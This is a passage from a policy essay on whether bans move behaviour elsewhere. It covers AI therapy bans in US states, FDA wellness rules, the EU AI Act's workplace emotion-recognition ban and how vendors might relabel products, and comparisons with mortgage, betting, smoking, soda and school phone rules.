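Ash's maker, which markets it as the first AI designed for therapy, withdrew it from Illinois within two weeks of the signing. Rinehart reports that the company told users the state was "currently figuring out how to set policies around services like Ash" and that the company would not operate there in the meantime. The withdrawal shows that a company may leave a state before anyone fines it.

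Ash was already a consumer product, so a user who replaced it with ChatGPT did not leave an institution. But we can calculate displacement the same way if we count use of purpose-built therapy apps as the use the ban removes.

A large share of these users may well have switched to another chatbot, since they chose Ash themselves and many would already have had another one on their phones. But some had probably stopped using Ash before the block.

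Even a high displacement rate might involve few people. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to the Pew surveys mentioned earlier. If Illinois is typical, about 5 million of its roughly 10 million adults do. Suppose 500,000 of them, or one in ten, sometimes ask a chatbot for emotional support. Suppose also that 20,000 residents lost an AI therapist because of the act, and that 12,000 of them then turned to ChatGPT for support for the first time. The displacement rate would be 0.6, but the number of people using general-purpose chatbots for support would rise by only 2.4%.

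All of these numbers except the Pew share and the population are invented, but the ratio is probably roughly right. General-purpose chatbots have far more users than any therapy app, so a ban could move most of the use it stops to chatbots and still account for very little of the reliance on ChatGPT that worries people. For the same reason, a ban can't do much to reduce that reliance.

### Is ChatGPT worse than what it replaces?

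The best-known failures don't show that general-purpose chatbots are more dangerous than therapy bots. R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* mentions a chatbot that was built to treat eating disorders and gave weight loss tips. Illinois officials cite a case in which an AI therapist advised an invented user with a history of addiction to take a little methamphetamine. This was a test, and no patient was harmed.

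Nobody can work out a rate of harm from such cases without knowing how many conversations went well. The cases are also old by AI standards. The chatbots available in Illinois at the end of 2026 are much more capable than those of mid-2025. They don't necessarily handle a crisis better, but an old failure is a poor guide to their behaviour.

The harm from switching also depends on what people used before. A client who loses a chatbot that a therapist checked every week will probably be worse off with ChatGPT, because nobody will notice if the conversations become harmful. It is harder to tell whether someone who loses a standalone therapy app will be worse off. The app may have had better crisis procedures than ChatGPT, or it may have been little more than an interface to a similar model.

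Some people would be better off after switching to a general-purpose chatbot. The Consumer Federation of America's *Illinois Passes Commonsense Controls on Use of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) describes a complaint that the federation and other groups filed about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The groups alleged that the characters impersonated licensed therapists, gave out made-up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. A person who leaves a character like that for ordinary ChatGPT may get similar advice but is less likely to mistake it for a professional's.

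The effect of a ban can depend heavily on the mix of conversations it ends. Suppose a ban ends 1,000 conversations a month with fake therapists, each of which does two units of harm, and 200 supervised conversations, each of which does one unit of good. Everyone moves to ChatGPT, where each conversation does half a unit of harm. The ban cuts net harm by two-thirds, from 1,800 units (2,000 − 200) to 600 (1,200 × 0.5), even though all of the use moved.

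If we swap the sizes of the two groups, the ban ends 200 conversations with fake therapists and 1,000 supervised ones. Before the ban, the fake therapists did 400 units of harm and the supervised conversations did 1,000 units of good, a net benefit of 600. Afterwards there are again 600 units of harm, so the same ban with the same displacement rate has made things worse.

To replace these invented figures, researchers would have to test a therapy bot against a current general-purpose chatbot. A trial that compares a therapy bot with a waiting list can show that the bot helps, but not that it helps more than ChatGPT would. Testers who send scripted crisis messages to ChatGPT can count dangerous replies, but they don't learn whether real users feel better a month later. A useful trial would randomly assign people with similar symptoms to a therapy bot, a general-purpose chatbot or neither,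 record their symptoms and any crises, and repeat the comparison when the models change. It should include a group whose therapist reads the conversations, because clients in Illinois lose that supervision.

### The dispute over supervision

Critics' best argument is that the bans keep professionals away from a practice that will go on without them. R Street Institute gives the example of a therapist who wants to use AI for social-skills role-play or structured anxiety exercises as part of a treatment plan. The Illinois act forbids this, however carefully the therapist monitors it. Licensing rules already allowed sanctions against a therapist who let AI work unsupervised or used it without informed consent. If that is right, the new limits on therapists mostly remove supervised uses, which are probably the safest.

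R Street also objects that Illinois therapists can't oversee a study in which people with mental health needs talk to an AI, even if the study's only purpose is to catch dangerous advice before the AI is released. The act has no exception for research, though Colorado, Rhode Island and Vermont each included one.

The group overstates the difference when it claims that an unlicensed life coach may guide a client through a chatbot session but a psychologist may not. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials, but not life coaching, so a coach who used AI to offer services for improving a client's mental health would seem to need a licence. The claim does hold if the coach sticks to something like confidence at work and never says they offer therapy, because a psychologist who let the same chatbot encourage a distressed client could be fined.

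Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* raises a similar worry, arguing that the law could deny residents a new form of safe and effective care. That depends on whether such care exists. A company that believes it has an effective treatment can try to prove it in a trial, but this is harder if the state also bars therapists from helping to run the trial.

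The strongest argument for the bans is that they protect people from deception. People in distress can't easily judge whether advice is competent, so they rely on a licence as evidence that somebody has checked. A chatbot with a made-up licence number abuses that trust. The Consumer Federation of America applauds Illinois for acting against companies that use AI to bypass professional standards. A ban on posing as a therapist can succeed even if people still ask chatbots for comfort, just as a ban on fake doctors doesn't fail because people take medical advice from friends. But Tennessee's short law pursues this aim without restricting therapists, so the argument does little to justify the limits on what therapists may do.

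Supporters of those limits also argue that clinics might use AI to save money. At a hearing in 2024, experts told Illinois legislators to be wary of the idea that AI can be "a cheaper alternative to expert medical care", according to the IDFPR release. A client who has waited months for an appointment can't easily refuse the chatbot that a clinic offers instead. To that extent, the limits resemble the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, which still serves its purpose even if people choose to use the technology at home.

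Rhode Island's law shows how hard it is to allow supervised use without letting clinics use chatbots to cut costs. A clinic could hold one intake appointment, obtain consent and leave most of the conversations to a chatbot. The therapist must provide "reasonable therapeutic oversight", but a busy clinic may take that to mean very little. Illinois avoids this problem by banning chatbot therapy however well it is supervised.

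Rinehart suspects the act is motivated by economic protectionism, and the state's release lists protecting the jobs of behavioural health providers among the act's benefits. We can't tell from the motive whether the act helps patients, but it is a reason to be careful with endorsements from the professions. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, for example, helped to develop the act and called it a win for public protection and professional integrity.

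The professions aren't united. In *Bills to regulate AI ‘therapy’ may miss the mark*, Souter (2026) reports that Rick Barnett, chair of the Vermont Psychological Association's legislative committee, had concerns about the state's bill while it was before the legislature.

The critics have the better argument about displacement in Illinois, Nevada and Maine, where a client can't keep using a supervised chatbot. Their argument is weaker in Rhode Island and Vermont, and they have hardly any in Tennessee. Supporters are right that stopping fake therapists is worthwhile almost no matter how many users move to general-purpose chatbots.

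### Comparing states with and without a ban

An ordinary survey would be far too small to measure displacement. Researchers could ask people in Illinois and a neighbouring state without a ban, such as Indiana, whether they use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, once before the ban and once after. In the invented example above, the share of Illinois adults who do so rises from 5% to 5.12%. With 1,000 people in each state each time, the margin of error on the difference between the two states' changes would be about 2.7 percentage points, more than twenty times the effect. Finding no difference would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the people who lost a product switched to general-purpose chatbots.

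A better study would follow the users Ash blocked in Illinois. Ash could invite them, and a similar group in states where it still operates, to report their use of other chatbots for a few months. The second group would show how much chatbot use was growing without the block. Someone other than Ash should run the study, since the company has an interest in showing that its users moved to worse products.

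Comparing states with different laws would also help. Therapy clients in Illinois and Rhode Island have both lost standalone therapy apps, but only those in Illinois have lost their therapist's chatbot as well. If ChatGPT use rises more among clients in Illinois than among similar clients in Rhode Island, the limits on therapists are the likely reason. Tennessee offers a check, because its law removes so little that a sharp rise in ChatGPT use there would probably have another cause.

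California may be the most useful comparison for the states with full bans. Its legislators also passed a ban, so the state may share their worries about AI therapy, but the governor vetoed it and residents kept their apps. Researchers would have to account for California's law on companion chatbots, which could affect what the therapy apps and ChatGPT do in a crisis.

Any such study should also record who began seeing a human therapist. If a good share of the people who lose an AI therapist find a human one, a ban could help clients overall even if some switch to general-purpose chatbots. But if most of these clients are on waiting lists or can't pay for a therapist, they are more likely to end up using ChatGPT or getting no help.

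## How do companies move a product across the line a ban draws?

Companies can get round a ban by changing how they describe a product, whom they sell it to or what data it analyses, often while the product does much the same thing as before. Economists have measured this kind of regulatory arbitrage in finance, but the evidence for AI is mostly stories about a handful of companies.

### What a supplier gains and pays

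A supplier gains by moving a product across the line when the benefits of lighter rules outweigh the drawbacks of the move. It may avoid paying for a clinical trial or waiting years for approval, or it may keep selling in a market that the ban would have closed. But it may have to redesign the product and give up its most attractive claim about it. A regulator may also look at what the product does and decide that the stricter rules still apply.

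Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting an app approved as a treatment would cost its maker $10 million, and that the right to call it a treatment would bring in $7 million. The maker would lose $3 million by seeking approval. If selling the app as "self-care" carries expected fines of only $1 million, the maker will relabel it. But if insurers paid for approved apps, and approval brought in $15 million, the maker would do better to seek it. A regulator can therefore discourage relabeling by making approval cheaper or more profitable, as well as by punishing companies that avoid it.

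How hard it is to move a product across the line depends heavily on how legislators define the product. If they define it by what the maker says it is for, the company may need only an afternoon to reword its website, as when Earkick's makers stopped calling their chatbot a counsellor. If they define it by what it does, engineers have to remove a feature that customers may want.

There are still good reasons to regulate by stated purpose. An otherwise harmless sleep diary becomes risky when someone uses it instead of seeing a doctor about depression, and the maker's claims affect whether people use it that way. Stated purpose is also easier to check, because regulators can read advertisements but can't test every app.

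### "Manage stress" or "treat an anxiety disorder"

American medical device law relies on stated purpose more than most laws do. Since 2016, software has not counted as a medical device if it is intended to support a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains where it draws the line in *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January. If a wellness product is low-risk, the agency doesn't intend to examine whether it is a device or whether it meets the rules for devices, so the maker can skip review before sale and the usual duty to report injuries.

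The same code could fall under different FDA policies depending on what its maker says it does. An app that coaches breathing and records sleep is a wellness product if its maker says it helps people manage stress. The maker may also say that tracking sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", as part of a healthy lifestyle. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) classes software with this second type of claim under "enforcement discretion", meaning the FDA could apply the device rules but chooses not to. If the maker says the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the wellness policy no longer covers it.

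A product must be low-risk as well as suitably described. It isn't low-risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or could endanger people unless specific controls are in place. The FDA also expects advertisements and on-screen claims to stay within the stated purpose, so a company can't call its product "self-care" in its terms of service and a "treatment for depression" in its advertising.

It is harder to say whether a chatbot that talks with suicidal people can be low-risk, whatever its maker calls it. The guidance's examples of wellness products that are too risky are sunlamps, lasers and brain stimulators, which offer little help in judging a conversation. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the 2026 update deals with wearable sensors and does not specifically address AI products. The maker of a calming chatbot can reasonably think it counts as a wellness product, but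 can't be sure.

The FDA has started to work on this. An advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asked how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, but a discussion paper creates no new duties.

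The FDA has not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) counted 1,614 authorised AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 and found no such product among them. Moen works for an app company with an interest in the subject, but anyone can check the FDA's public list. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but it is not conversational AI. A chatbot maker must therefore choose between marketing its product for wellness now and seeking a medical authorisation that no comparable product has received.

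### Why Woebot closed

Woebot was a chatbot that led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety and depression. It started on Facebook Messenger in 2017, and its maker, Woebot Health, retired it on June 30, 2025. The company had not always tried to avoid the FDA. In 2021 the agency gave the company's postpartum depression treatment a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up review of promising devices, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

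The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that the company struggled with these requirements even before it tried to add generative AI. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, made this harder because the FDA had not told developers how to test products built on them. Darcy also complained more broadly, in STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it.

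Darcy kept the company open, and nine people stayed to work on a new product. Aguilar writes that this time they would "steer clear of FDA".

The founder's explanation is unusually direct evidence that a supplier chose the lighter rules because the stricter ones cost too much. But founders may prefer to blame a regulator rather than a weak business, and by 2025 Woebot also had to compete with free general-purpose chatbots. We also don't know whether the new product will do the same job as the old one. If it does something that really isn't treatment, the company has changed its business and there is no arbitrage.

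The FDA had not reviewed the versions of Woebot that most people used, either. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* carries a notice that the agency had not evaluated or cleared the versions for adults, adolescents and new mothers. Users who moved to ChatGPT therefore lost a carefully designed wellness product, not an FDA-approved treatment. The public also lost a company that was trying to get a chatbot through review.

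Other closures had different causes. Lazzaro's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025) reports that Joe Braidwood closed Yara AI, a therapy app launched in 2024, after deciding that it was too dangerous. In Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025), Braidwood says that AI becomes dangerous "the moment someone truly vulnerable reaches out". Calling Yara a wellness product would not have solved that problem, because vulnerable people could still have used it.

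Kintsugi, a Californian startup, spent seven years developing software that detects signs of depression and anxiety from how a person speaks. It closed after failing to get FDA clearance in time, according to techyes' *Depression detecting ai kintsugi clinical ai startup shut down* (2026), a repost of a news article. It released most of its technology as open source, so other developers can build on it for purposes that need no clearance. One suggested use, detecting deepfake audio, would be fairly harmless. Another company could try to sell the technology to employers, though the article gives no sign that anyone has.

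### One voice-analysis system under the EU ban

In the EU, an employer who bought such software would have to consider Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act. Since February 2, 2025, the article has banned selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as data about a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the *Prohibited practices* page of Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

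Suppose a company sells a system that labels each speaker on a phone call as angry, sad or calm. Whether the ban applies depends on which speakers the system monitors and what it analyses.

| What the system analyses | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Voices of call-centre employees | Yes, with a narrow exception for training |
| Voices of job applicants | Yes |
| Voices of customers | No |
| Voice of someone learning a language at home | No, unless an educational institution requires the app |
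| Written messages instead of voices | No |

The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly to include home offices, video calls, contractors and volunteers. The ban also covers the whole employment relationship, "from recruitment to dismissal" (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*), so a vendor can't avoid it by selling the system for job interviews.

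But an employer may use the system to train staff if the results never reach the personnel department and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. A vendor could therefore sell the same software as a coaching tool. Whether that is legal depends on who sees the results, and an inspector would find that hard to check from outside.

The simplest way to move a product across the line is to have it track the customers on a call instead of the employees. The guidelines allow a call centre to track customers' anger, for example to help employees cope with it. The company must then avoid tracking the employee on the same call. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the guidelines treat this problem only superficially. Even if the system ignores the employee's voice, its results can reveal something about the employee, because a manager may draw conclusions about the manner of someone whose callers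 usually end the call angry.

The vendor could also analyze words instead of voices. The guidelines place emotion analysis of written text outside the ban because text isn't biometric data. By that reasoning, an employer could transcribe calls and score the transcripts for anger. A manager might learn much the same thing from this as from scoring the voice, and sometimes more. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it uncertain whether the ban covers emotion inference when it is a secondary function, as in a tool that mainly transcribes meetings.

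Renaming the output is less likely to work, because under the guidelines a vendor can't escape the ban by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. But the guidelines do distinguish expressions from emotions. According to *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a system may observe that a candidate is smiling but may not infer that the candidate is happy. For instance, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera.

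A vendor might try to avoid the ban by giving managers a smile count and leaving them to guess what it means. If the count plainly stands in for happiness, a regulator could still apply the ban, because the guidelines cover expressions that a system uses to infer emotions. The ban is also weak on fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state and not an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the line between physical states and emotions is thin, and that the guidelines don't explain whether "mood" counts as an emotion.

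### Exceptions for medicine and safety

An employer can't escape the ban by calling the system a health programme, because the medical exception is narrow under the guidelines. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. The exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or wellbeing, or systems for detecting burnout or depression at work. So a European employer could not use software like Kintsugi's to screen staff for depression, even with good intentions. A tool that helps an autistic employee to read colleagues' emotions could qualify.

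The safety exception covers life and health but not property. A supermarket can't use it to look for nervous cashiers who might be stealing. A factory may measure anxiety or loss of concentration if they create a specific danger, for example around hazardous machines or chemicals, but can't then use the data to judge performance. The employer should always ask whether something less intrusive would work. Member states can give workers more protection, for example by forbidding medical uses too.

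These limits remove much of the benefit of relabelling a product as medical or protective. Under the FDA's wellness policy, a maker in the United States avoids review by making a weaker health claim, whereas an employer in the EU who wants the exception has to support a stronger one.

### What remains illegal or regulated outside the ban

A voice system that analyses only customers falls outside the ban, but the AI Act still regulates it as high-risk. Its provider will have to manage its risks, document how it works and have its conformity with the Act assessed. Under Article 50(3), whoever uses the system must also tell people that it is analysing their emotions.

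In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the heavier of these duties, the high-risk requirements for systems of this type, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The ban stayed in force, and the transparency duties generally applied from August 2, 2026, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. A call centre therefore has to tell customers about the analysis, but the vendor doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027.

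The postponement also gives vendors a reason to hurry. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.) This exemption may help less than it seems, because AI companies update their products often and a vendor that stops updating will fall behind. The exemption applies only to the European Union's high-risk rules, so it does not help a vendor whose product is banned.

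Data protection law applies to all of these uses. In 2022, before the AI Act was adopted, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the General Data Protection Regulation by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. A vendor that switches from analysing employees to analysing customers may therefore avoid the AI Act's ban but still break data protection law.

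Switching from biometric data to text takes a product outside more of the Act's rules. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, so a system that uses only text falls outside the ban, the high-risk category for emotion recognition and the duty to tell people the system is in use. It may still be high-risk under the Act's separate category for managing workers if an employer uses it to evaluate staff. Vendors that sell to employers probably find switching to text the most tempting way around the ban.

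### What have vendors done since February 2025?

The evidence on vendors is anecdotal, and the best-documented cases are American. Woebot, Earkick and Kintsugi were responding to medical device or therapy rules, not to the EU's emotion ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the ban relies on the Budapest Bank case as precedent and doesn't describe any enforcement under Article 5(1)(f). The claim that European vendors will switch from analysing employees to customers, or from voices to text, is therefore a prediction.

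A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by checking archived copies of vendors' websites to see which companies advertised emotion analysis of employees in 2024 and what those companies advertised in 2026. Comparing these with the same companies' American pages would help separate the effect of the ban from a general loss of interest in the technology. Websites would show only how the companies described their software, so the researcher would have to test the software to learn whether it had changed too.

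If vendors switched from analysing employees to analysing customers, the ban would still protect employees, which was its main purpose. But the ban would fail if vendors switched from employees' voices to employees' text, because the same manager would still judge the same people in much the same way.

### The case for a ban in every setting

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, argued to the Dutch data protection authority that the EU should ban emotion recognition everywhere (*Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act*, 2024).

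The first part of the argument is that the technology doesn't work. People hide their feelings, and cultures express them differently. EPIC cites a review of more than 1,000 studies which found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to emotion, because people who feel the same thing don't consistently make the same face. It also cites evidence that these systems rate Black people's faces as more negative than white people's, even when the expressions are identical. Audio systems have problems too. When ProPublica tested an "aggression detector" sold to American schools, coughing, cheering and loud laughter set it off.

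EPIC adds that the technology would be unacceptable even if it read emotions correctly, because it would then invade privacy more deeply, and people who knew it was in use might stop expressing themselves freely.

If these arguments are right, they apply to customers as much as to employees. A system that misreads an angry employee will also misread an angry caller. EU lawmakers themselves gave poor reliability as one reason for the ban, so it is odd that the ban protects employees but not customers. Their other reason, the imbalance of power, does support a narrower ban, because an error in a performance review can keep someone from being promoted, while an error in a language app is a nuisance. But customers aren't always free to refuse analysis either, for example when they phone the only bank that will lend to them.

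EPIC's evidence is stronger for schools and workplaces than for its wider conclusion. Most of its examples come from those two settings, because the Dutch authority had asked about them, and the large review covered faces, not voices. A ban is also harder to justify for an app that an adult chooses freely and can delete. Banning companies from analysing customers who have no real choice would address most of EPIC's concerns and still allow such apps.

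A ban in every setting would stop companies from avoiding the rules by using a product on customers instead of employees. If the ban kept the Act's definition of emotion recognition, companies could still get around it by analyzing text. Preventing that would take a rule that applies regardless of the data source. EPIC counts text analysis as a form of emotion recognition, so its ban might well include such a rule.

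### How much did bank rules move the mortgage business?

The best measurement of regulatory arbitrage comes from American mortgages. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital against some of their mortgage business and supervised many of them more strictly. Non-bank lenders, which economists often call shadow banks, take no deposits and didn't face the same rules. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* that shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

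Online lenders were also making it easier to apply for a loan, so the researchers compared places where the new regulatory burdens hit local banks harder with places where they hit them less. Banks cut back more where the burdens were heavier, and non-banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the mortgage market, the researchers attributed about 60% of the growth in non-bank lending to regulation and about 30% to technology.

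The 60% is a share of the non-banks' growth, not of the lending that banks lost, so it is not a displacement rate. Suppose banks made 100 fewer loans because of the rules, and non-banks made 100 more, 60 of them because of the rules. The displacement rate would be 0.6. If banks had instead lost 200 loans to the rules, the rate would be 0.3, although regulation would still explain 60% of the non-banks' growth. The 60% is also a model estimate, so it depends on assumptions about how lenders compete.

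Mortgage lending could move easily from banks to non-banks because borrowers hardly had to change anything. They got the same kind of loan, and most people care more about the interest rate than about whether the lender is a bank.

Non-banks have no depositors to protect, so the shift reduced risk in that respect. But they sold most of their loans to buyers with government backing, so taxpayers could still lose money if borrowers stopped paying.

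### Sports bets as financial contracts

Prediction markets show how a company can enter a closed market by changing a product's legal category. They sell contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. In January 2025 Kalshi, an American exchange, began offering contracts on sports results across the country, including in Texas and California, where sports betting is illegal. For example, paying 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if a team wins is equivalent to betting on the team at odds of two to three.

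Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps, a type of financial derivative. Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission exclusive authority over swaps on the exchanges it licenses, so Kalshi says state gambling laws don't apply. State regulators reply that the contracts are ordinary bets, and that Congress didn't legalise sports betting nationwide in a law about derivatives.

Federal trial judges disagreed in 2025. A judge in New Jersey sided with Kalshi in April, and one in Maryland sided with the state in August. A judge in Nevada first protected Kalshi from the state's regulators and then withdrew the protection in November. The losing sides appealed, so the law was still unsettled at the end of 2025.

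Crossing this line took far more than editing a website. Kalshi needed a federal licence, which it had held since 2020, and had to follow federal rules on matters such as market manipulation. It followed these rules instead of state betting rules, and they were not written with gambling addiction in mind. Many states set a minimum age of 21 for sports betting, for example, while Kalshi accepts customers at 18.

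## Did bans on smoking, soft drinks and phones in certain places move the habit elsewhere?

Smoking bans in public places don't seem to have driven much smoking into the home, but most of the phone use that school bans in England prevented may have moved to other times of day. The evidence on soft drink bans is more limited, and the clearest sign of displacement is people switching to other sugary drinks. These bans resemble AI bans more closely than police patrols or bank rules do, because they all cover a legal product that people can still use at home.

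### Smoke in bars and smoke at home

The main evidence that smoking bans can backfire comes from measurements of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Cotinine takes about 20 hours to fall by half, so a non-smoker's level shows how much smoke they have recently breathed in, whether in a bar or a living room.

Adda and Cornaglia (2006), in *The Effect of Taxes and Bans on Passive Smoking*, analysed cotinine in 29,667 American non-smokers between 1988 and 2002. They scored each state's smoking restrictions from 0 (none) to 3 (a total ban) and compared changes in cotinine between states that tightened their rules and other states. Tighter rules made no clear difference overall, but cotinine fell when states tightened rules in schools and shopping malls, and rose when they tightened rules in restaurants and other places where people go out.

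The economists argue that smokers who couldn't light up in a restaurant smoked at home instead, near their families. To test this, they looked at children, who seldom go to bars. If a child's cotinine rises after a bar ban, the extra smoke must come from somewhere else. They report that differences between smoking and non-smoking families, and between seasons, support their explanation. A later version of the paper, Adda and Cornaglia's *The effect of bans and taxes on passive smoking* (2009), uses data on how people spend their time as further evidence of displacement. It also finds that bans did little to make smokers quit.

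The estimated effect of restaurant and bar rules is suspiciously large. Tightening the rules by one standard deviation raised cotinine by more than 0.2 nanograms per millilitre, when the average non-smoker had 0.44. For most rules, a standard deviation within a state was 0.2 to 0.3 points on the three-point scale. If the estimate uses a standard deviation of that size, going from no rule to a total ban would add at least 2 nanograms per millilitre, which is more than the average of 1.47 among non-smokers who lived with smokers.

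No state in the data made such a jump, so the sum mainly shows that the estimate can't be scaled up to a full ban. The estimate for shopping malls is about as large in the opposite direction. This may be because states tightened several rules at about the same time, which would make their effects hard to separate.

Most later studies found no shift into the home. *Impact of public smoking bans on children's exposure to tobacco smoke* (Nanninga, Lhachimi and Bolte, 2018) pooled 15 studies of children's exposure at home before and after a ban. Children were 28% less likely to be exposed after the ban. Only two studies reported a rise, and one of these was statistically significant.

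### Why the smoking studies disagree

Part of the 28% fall would probably have happened without any ban. Almost none of the 15 studies had a comparison group, and exposure was already falling in some places. In Adda and Cornaglia's data, American non-smokers' cotinine halved between 1988 and 2002, in states with and without tighter rules. A downward trend like this can hide displacement, because smoking at home can fall overall even if a ban moves some smoking there. With AI, growing use has the opposite effect and makes displacement look larger than it is.

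But a better-controlled American study, *Impact of Comprehensive Smoking Bans on the Health of Infants and Children*, also found no displacement. It used changes in state and county laws over time, as Adda and Cornaglia had used changes in state rules. It found that bans reduced smoking inside the home, and it found no sign that smokers, with or without children, had moved their smoking there.

The findings may conflict partly because the studies covered different types of ban. Adda and Cornaglia mostly observed small changes in partial restrictions, while 11 of the 15 studies in the later review covered comprehensive national laws. Sending smokers to a separate area of a restaurant probably does less to change their views about smoking near other people than banning smoking in every restaurant and bar.

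The average also combines homes with and without smokers. *Recent Contributions of Air- and Biomarkers to the Control of Secondhand Smoke*, a research review, reports that after Scotland's ban, cotinine fell by 49% among adult non-smokers in non-smoking households, but by only 16% among those who lived with smokers. The 16% fall could have been due to chance. Similarly, American children with no smoke at home had less cotinine if their county had extensive smoking bans, but those with smoke at home did not.

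So the people most at risk from displacement gained little from the bans, though these figures don't show that the bans harmed them. But Adda and Cornaglia estimated that a total ban would raise cotinine by 0.06 nanograms among poorer non-smokers, who are more likely to live with a smoker. They found that tighter rules lowered the level among richer people.

Two studies of Hong Kong's 2007 smoking ban found opposite results. One, of children aged 7 to 10, found the only significant rise in smoke exposure in the pooled review. The other, *Secondhand Smoke Exposure and Maternal Action to Protect Children from Secondhand Smoke*, looked at smoking families with younger children and found less smoke exposure at home after the law. Fathers hardly changed how much they smoked, but fewer smoked in front of their children, and more mothers acted to keep smoke away from the children. Lower nicotine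 levels in the hair of mothers and children supported the parents' reports.

Comprehensive smoking bans probably don't increase children's exposure to smoke at home on average, though they may in some smoking families. We can't calculate a displacement rate for any of these bans, because the studies measured exposure or whether people smoked at home, not how many cigarettes people smoked at home instead of in bars.

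Higher cigarette taxes reduced exposure more reliably in Adda and Cornaglia's data. A 10% rise in the tax lowered non-smokers' cotinine by 3–4%, and the effect was largest among children aged 4 to 8. Smokers pay the tax on every cigarette, so they can't avoid it by smoking at home.

### Soda bans that left other sugary drinks on sale

Many American high schools stopped selling soda but kept selling other sugary drinks that were arguably as much of a problem. *How State Taxes and Policies Targeting Soda Consumption Modify the Association*, a study of school vending machines, reports that the share of high-school students who could buy soda at school fell from 53.6% in 2006–07 to 25.3% in 2010–11. In 2010–11, 87.8% could still buy some kind of sugary drink there.

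Students in states that banned only soda in schools seem to have switched to other drinks. *The association between state bans on soda only and adolescent substitution* used a 2010 national survey to compare students by whether their state banned soda in schools and whether they had access to vending machines with sugary drinks. It links soda-only bans to students drinking more sports drinks, energy drinks, coffee, tea and other sweetened drinks. The survey was taken at one point in time, so some of the difference may have existed before the bans.

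This is a switch between products rather than a move to another place of purchase, because a student could buy the sports drink from the same machine. An official who counted only soda sales would still have called the ban a success.

Broader standards for school food and drink may have done better. *Effectiveness of school food environment policies on children's dietary behaviors*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that such standards cut children's usual consumption of sugary drinks by 0.18 servings a day, or one serving every five or six days, but that estimate rests on only three interventions. Other studies, which measured consumption in school, found a fall of 0.02 servings a day, too small to distinguish from zero.

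These figures can't be used to work out a displacement rate because they come from different groups of children. Subtracting the fall of 0.02 servings at school from the total fall of 0.18 would imply that consumption elsewhere fell by 0.16, a displacement rate of −8. Students would then have given up eight servings elsewhere for every serving that the standards stopped at school, a diffusion of benefits too large to be believable. A usable study would have to record what the same students drank at school and elsewhere.

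A study of a school soft drink ban would also have to record where the drinks came from. *Association Between Student Purchases of Beverages During the School Commute* (Grummon, Oliva et al., 2015) points out that students can buy sugary drinks in shops on the way to school. A student who drinks one of these at lunch is using an outside product inside the school, much like a pupil who opens ChatGPT on a private phone in class.

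### Forty minutes less at school

Of these cases, only a study of phones in English schools allows a rough estimate of the displacement rate. Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025), in *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing*, surveyed 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 secondary schools. Twenty of the schools banned recreational phone use during the school day. The other ten allowed it, though nearly all limited it to certain times or areas.

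The table shows how pupils at schools with bans differed from other pupils, after the researchers adjusted for differences between pupils and between schools.

| Time per day | Difference at schools with bans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use in school | −40 minutes | −55 to −26 |
| Phone use over a whole weekday | +1 minute | −29 to +32 |
| Phone use on a weekend day | +35 minutes | −19 to +90 |
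| Social media in school | −32 minutes | −44 to −22 |
| Social media over a whole weekday | +15 minutes | −11 to +41 |

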